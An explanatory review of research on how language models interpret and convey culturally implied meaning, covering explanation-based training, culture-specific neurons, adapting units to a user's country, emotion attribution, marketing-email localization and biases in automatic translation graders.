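Three small models from 2024, with between 1 and 2 billion parameters, scored on average 11.12 points higher when they learned from explanations than when they were trained only on the answers. The best, Gemma 2 2B, reached an F1 of 93.3 out of 100, about as good as Llama 3.1 70B, which is roughly 35 times as large but had no special training for the task. In one example, someone asks whether an area is crowded and busy, and the reply is "It never sleeps." A model trained with explanations reasoned that a place that is always active is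 likely to be crowded and answered yes, while a model trained only on answers chose no.

GPT-4o mini (2024) wrote both the explanations of the right answers and the replies in two of the three test sets, so the models may have partly learned its style. But Gemma 2 2B's F1 also rose on replies that people wrote, from 79.2 with answers alone to 90.9 with explanations.

Sravanthi and colleagues report an average gain of 16.1 points on tasks that the models had not trained for, but this figure overstates how well the skill carried over. Most of that gain came from tasks where the models trained only on answers did extremely badly. On three tests of whether one sentence follows from another, two of them about figurative language, Gemma 2 2B averaged 59.0 before any special training and 62.3 after training with explanations, and the trained model still misread some sarcasm.

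This work also used only English, and Sravanthi and colleagues leave culture-specific hints as an open question. Extending the method to Tamil would be harder than translating the data. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini the right answer for each English reply, so the model only had to explain why that answer was right. A model that hasn't learned a Tamil convention might explain even a right answer incorrectly, so native speakers would have to write the explanations or at least check them.

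### Culture neurons

Another way to separate culture from language is to look inside the models. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) studied four open models from 2023 to 2025 and six languages: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. A neuron in these models is a small unit that activates for some inputs and not others.

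They first looked for neurons specific to a language by running Wikipedia text through each model. Suppose a neuron is active for 30% of the tokens in Persian and 2% in each of the other five languages. Dividing each figure by the total of 40% gives shares of 0.75 for Persian and 0.05 for each of the others. The entropy of these shares measures how evenly the neuron's activity is spread:

entropy = −(sum of each share × the logarithm of that share)

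This neuron has an entropy of about 1.4 bits, compared with about 2.6 bits for a neuron equally active in all six languages. Namazifard and Galke selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

They repeated the procedure with cultural material, including proverbs, irony, social norms and answers to surveys about values. On average, 56.7% of the neurons specific to a culture were not also specific to its language. When the researchers switched these neurons off, the model became worse at predicting text from that culture, with little effect on text from the other five cultures. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference.

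If models store culture partly apart from language, a model that has learned a Persian convention could apply it in an English conversation, or fail to apply it in a Persian one. Gaps in cultural knowledge and gaps in language would then need different fixes. The models also had more specialised neurons for Persian and Danish than for English, so a language with less training text doesn't necessarily have fewer neurons specialised for it.

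But some of the "culture neurons" may respond to language rather than culture. The method identified language neurons using Wikipedia, which is formal and factual, while the cultural collection includes slang, dialects and dialogue. A neuron that responds to informal Persian could be inactive on Persian Wikipedia and so be misclassified as a culture neuron. Giving the model English descriptions of Persian customs would help check this, since a neuron that tracks the culture should respond to them too.

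The experiments also measured only how well the models predicted text. Switching off a model's Persian culture neurons might make it worse at predicting a polite refusal without stopping it from interpreting the refusal as a no.

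## What models do with implied meaning when they reply or translate

A multiple-choice test lists the right interpretation among the options, so the model only has to recognise it. When someone asks a chatbot to answer an aunt's message or translate a joke, the model has to notice the hint, work out what it means and write something that fits. It can fail at the last step after managing the first two. In Yue and colleagues' Chinese test, CausalLM 14B picked more right answers than GPT-3.5 Turbo but explained the dialogues worse.

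Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, gave up to 14 models the same items in two roles. As listeners, the models judged whether a sentence was appropriate. As speakers, they had to produce it. In one German task, the speaker had to choose between words such as "the" and "a" (people say "the sun", not "a sun"). Qwen3 14B (2025) was 56 points better at judging the sentences than at choosing the word. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025) always chose the right word, but their judgments were 14 and 18 points less accurate.

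Another task used questions with a false assumption, such as how old the current king of France is. Mistral 7B (2023) challenged the assumption in only 2% of its replies to one set of questions, but correctly labelled just over 30% of replies when it acted as judge. This gap overstates the model's skill as a judge, because guessing among the three possible labels would score 33%. None of the tasks involved irony or hints, so they show only that skill at judging replies is a poor guide to skill at writing them.

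### Working out where a user is from, and using it

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested whether models adapt their answers to a user's country. It used units of measurement and currencies because each country has standard ones, so a program can mark the answers, whereas most replies to a hint are harder to mark.

In each conversation, a user and a chatbot discuss a picture, and the user ends with a request. For example, the user might ask for the temperature on a thermometer with both Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) wrote templates with two blanks and filled the blanks with details from ten countries. A French user might be called Antoine and give a phone number in the French format. Each conversation came in six versions.

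| Version | What the model saw |
|---|---|
| No history | Only the final question |
| Neutral | The conversation with neutral phrases in the blanks |
| One cue | The conversation up to the first cue, then the question |
| Two cues | The conversation up to the second cue, then the question |
| Full | The whole conversation with both cues |
| Explicit | The neutral conversation plus a statement such as "I am from France" |

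In one task, the models named the user's country. In a separate task, they answered the question with a number and a unit, and a program checked only the unit. The prompt for the second task told them to adapt the answer to the user's cultural background.

The team tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (2026), three sizes of Gemma 4 (2026), two sizes of Qwen3-VL (2025) and Llama 3.2 11B Vision (2024). Without cues, the best model in each family almost never named the right country but gave the right unit roughly 30% to 60% of the time. One cue raised country scores to around 80%, while unit scores rose much less. If unit scores had stayed the same, the gap between the two would have been 20 to 50 points, so the actual gap was somewhat smaller. With two cues, the models named nearly every country correctly but still did worse on units. Stating the country outright narrowed the gap for every model except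 Llama.

Even the unit scores may overstate how well the models adapt to users. Eight of the ten countries use metric units throughout, so a program that ignored the user and always answered in metric units and US dollars would get about 74% right, based on the published conversation counts. A model that scored 70% with cues might therefore not be adapting to users at all.

The gap closed for the best reasoning models when the prompt instructed them to work out the user's background before answering. They then did as well on units as on countries, or better, but the smaller Qwen and Gemma models still fell short. The stronger models therefore had the knowledge but didn't use it unprompted, as with the GPT models and the Chinese smile emoji.

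People who had lived in the countries gave the right unit 91% of the time. This figure is probably too high, because the team removed participants whose answers were mostly wrong. The required format also rules out giving the temperature in both scales, which may be the most helpful reply to a stranger.

Almost all the conversations were in English. In a small trial, the team translated the price questions into Korean, French and Portuguese. Qwen3-VL 32B then easily identified the country from the language, and the gap shrank. It still answered in dollars 29% of the time with no history and 5% with both cues. A Korean who writes to a chatbot in Korean may therefore see fewer of these mistakes than one who writes in English.

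Miao and colleagues also asked questions with no fixed answer, such as whether a clock shows afternoon, evening or night. Gemini's answers changed as cues appeared, but mostly in the same direction for every country. The first cue changed one answer from "evening" to "night" in nine of the ten countries, so it affected the reply without adapting it to the country. Hints are more like these questions than like questions about thermometers, so a study of hints can't treat a change in a model's reply alone as a sign of cultural understanding.

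### Naming a country or changing the language

Naming a country in the prompt or changing the prompt's language can alter which emotion a model expects in a situation. In *CULEMO*, Belay, Haj Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked models how a person would feel in 400 situations, such as seeing someone wear black to a wedding, and compared the answers with those of people in six countries. Adding "You live in India" to Hindi prompts raised the accuracy of GPT-4 (2023) by 21 points, while adding the equivalent sentence about Mexico to Spanish prompts raised it by one point. With the country named, GPT-4 matched Ethiopian answers 54% of the time in English and 29% in Amharic, but it matched Indian answers 40% of the time in both English and Hindi.

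In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had six models from 2023 to 2025 answer as Latin Americans. Here too, all six came closer to the human pattern overall with English prompts than with Spanish ones.

Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, found that telling models to answer as a person from one of 15 countries barely changed their accuracy. The country where the described event took place affected it more. But the correct answer was always the emotion the writer had reported, regardless of the assigned nationality, so the models' answers could have changed considerably between nationalities without much change in accuracy.

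### Marketing emails in 15 locales

In *Be My Cheese?*, Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate five English marketing emails for 15 combinations of language and place, such as Arabic in Egypt and Spanish in Mexico. The title is a frequent translation of "Will you brie mine?", the subject line of a cheese shop's Valentine's Day email. The study comes from Appen, which sells data services to AI developers.

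Five native speakers per locale rated each email from 0 to 3. The table gives the averages for the whole text.

| Model | Overall | Suits the audience | Style | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2.10 | 2.38 | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 1.97 | 2.25 | 2.08 | 2.10 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (2025) | 1.84 | 2.19 | 2.04 | 1.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (2025) | 1.72 | 2.05 | 1.98 | 1.77 |
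| gpt-oss 120B (2025) | 1.60 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 1.72 |
| Llama 4 (2025) | 1.47 | 1.81 | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Aya Expanse 8B (2024) | 1.09 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.21 |
| Average | 1.68 | 2.02 | 1.90 | 1.79 |

The differences among the top three were not statistically significant.

The raters also scored 25 phrases from the emails on the same scale. Holiday references averaged 2.20 and other cultural concepts 2.19, well above the 1.68 for whole emails. Idioms averaged 1.65 and puns 1.45. These averages exclude phrases that a model left in English. That happened most often with idioms, so 1.65 is somewhat too high as a measure of how well the models handled them.

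Puns such as "scent-sational" and "shore enough" would be hard for any translator. The study has no professional translations for comparison, so it doesn't show how much better a person would have done. It includes only four idioms, four puns and four holiday references. One of the holiday references is the discount code NYE2026, which a good translator would leave unchanged. Raters agreed only moderately, and least about puns.

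Van Doren and colleagues conclude that models are better at grammar than at "cultural resonance". The phrase scores fit that view, but nobody rated grammar separately, and every model got its highest mark for suiting the audience. The researchers also call for training data with more cultural knowledge, which is close to what Appen sells. Appen recruited the raters through its own platform, but it has published the emails and ratings, so others can check the results. Slator's *Cultural Localization Remains a Weak Spot for AI Translation, Appen Says* reports that Appen plans a version with speech, where tone could convey some of the humour.

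Machine translation can handle some puns. *Puns Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that systems from 2023 translated English puns into French only literally, and that judges counted about 17% of the results as successful. A later system, DSGT, often abandoned the literal wording and succeeded about 77% of the time. The two figures cover different sets of puns, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

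### Programs that grade translations

Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often score translations with a program. Older programs such as BLEU count the words that a translation shares with a human one. Newer ones such as COMET are trained on people's past ratings, and some versions need only the original and the translation. Researchers also use language models to score translations.

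Many of these graders prefer literal translations. A natural French version of "when pigs fly" is *quand les poules auront des dents* ("when hens have teeth"), while the word-for-word version puts flying pigs into French. Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, gave graders both kinds of translation for English idioms in nine languages and calculated:

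preference ratio = average score for literal translations ÷ average score for idiomatic translations

A ratio above 1 means the grader gives the literal version the better score. MetricX counts errors, so the ratio is inverted for that family. The table shows four of the 21 graders.

| Grader | Arabic | Chinese | French | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi (2022) | 1.23 | 1.07 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
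| Qwen3 32B (2025) | 1.04 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| MetricX-24 XXL (2024) | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Only Gemma 4 31B and the two larger versions of MetricX-24 preferred the idiomatic translation in all nine languages. The idioms were also fairly easy cases because each had a well-known equivalent in the other language, which hints usually don't have.

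Slang causes worse errors. In Chinese internet slang, *mǐ* ("metre") can mean money. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a comment asking how much something cost, which a literal translation turns into a question about how many metres the person bought. XCOMET, a metric related to COMET, scored that translation 0.88. Across 1,444 translations of Chinese social media posts into English, XCOMET scored those with severe errors higher on average (0.74) than those without errors (0.57). Training a translation model to raise its XCOMET score would therefore teach it to translate literally.

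Language models did better as graders but were still far from reliable. People scored the translations from 0 to 3, with equal numbers of translations at each score, so guessing would match their scores 25% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) matched them 46% of the time, GPT-5.5 (2026) 37% and Qwen3 235B (2025) 32%. Qwen3 235B may have done worse partly because its prompt had no worked examples, while the prompts for the other two did.

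Qiu and colleagues argue that the graders lack cultural knowledge, not reasoning ability. When they added short notes about the slang, the much smaller Qwen3 8B improved from 32% to 44%. However, their method for writing such notes shows the human score to the model that writes them, so the notes may have revealed part of the verdict.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer more support for this idea in *Beyond Literal Mapping*. They collected 7,530 human scores for Chinese and English translations of poetry, fiction, idioms and social media posts. Language models' scores were generally closer to the human ones than older programs' scores were, but the models misjudged slang that appeared after their training. A grader that could search the web and compare translations before scoring came closer to the human scores than any existing method.

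Findings conflict on how well automatic scores match human ratings of idiom translations. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* (2025) found a correlation of 0.85 between COMET and human ratings of Gemini 3's translations, against 0.17 for BLEU. In *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (2025), the correlations for literally translated idioms ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. The Chinese correlations may be lower partly because they cover only translations with the same kind of error. If nearly all of those translations are bad, even a good metric has few differences to detect. In Singh and colleagues' translations, automatic scores agreed least with human judgments on implicature (hinted meaning) and on words like "here".

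*Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a study of meme translation, cites evidence that language models tend to favour their own output when grading, and that their agreement with people varies widely by language pair.

### Tests and real use

None of these studies followed people using a chatbot or translation service for their own purposes. Miao and colleagues' conversations came from templates. Qiu and colleagues took posts from a Chinese platform but had models translate them for the study. Appen came closest, with adapted versions of real emails and models that anyone can use, but it used the same one-sentence prompt for every translation. A marketing team might explain the joke to the model, ask for alternatives or hire a native speaker to check the result.

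A translation service could learn more by recording how often people edit a translation or ask for another, but it would miss the errors that matter most to someone who can't read the original. If a Tamil host invites a guest to eat by saying "wet your hands and go" and the English translation reads as advice to wash, the guest has no reason to ask for another translation and may leave without eating.
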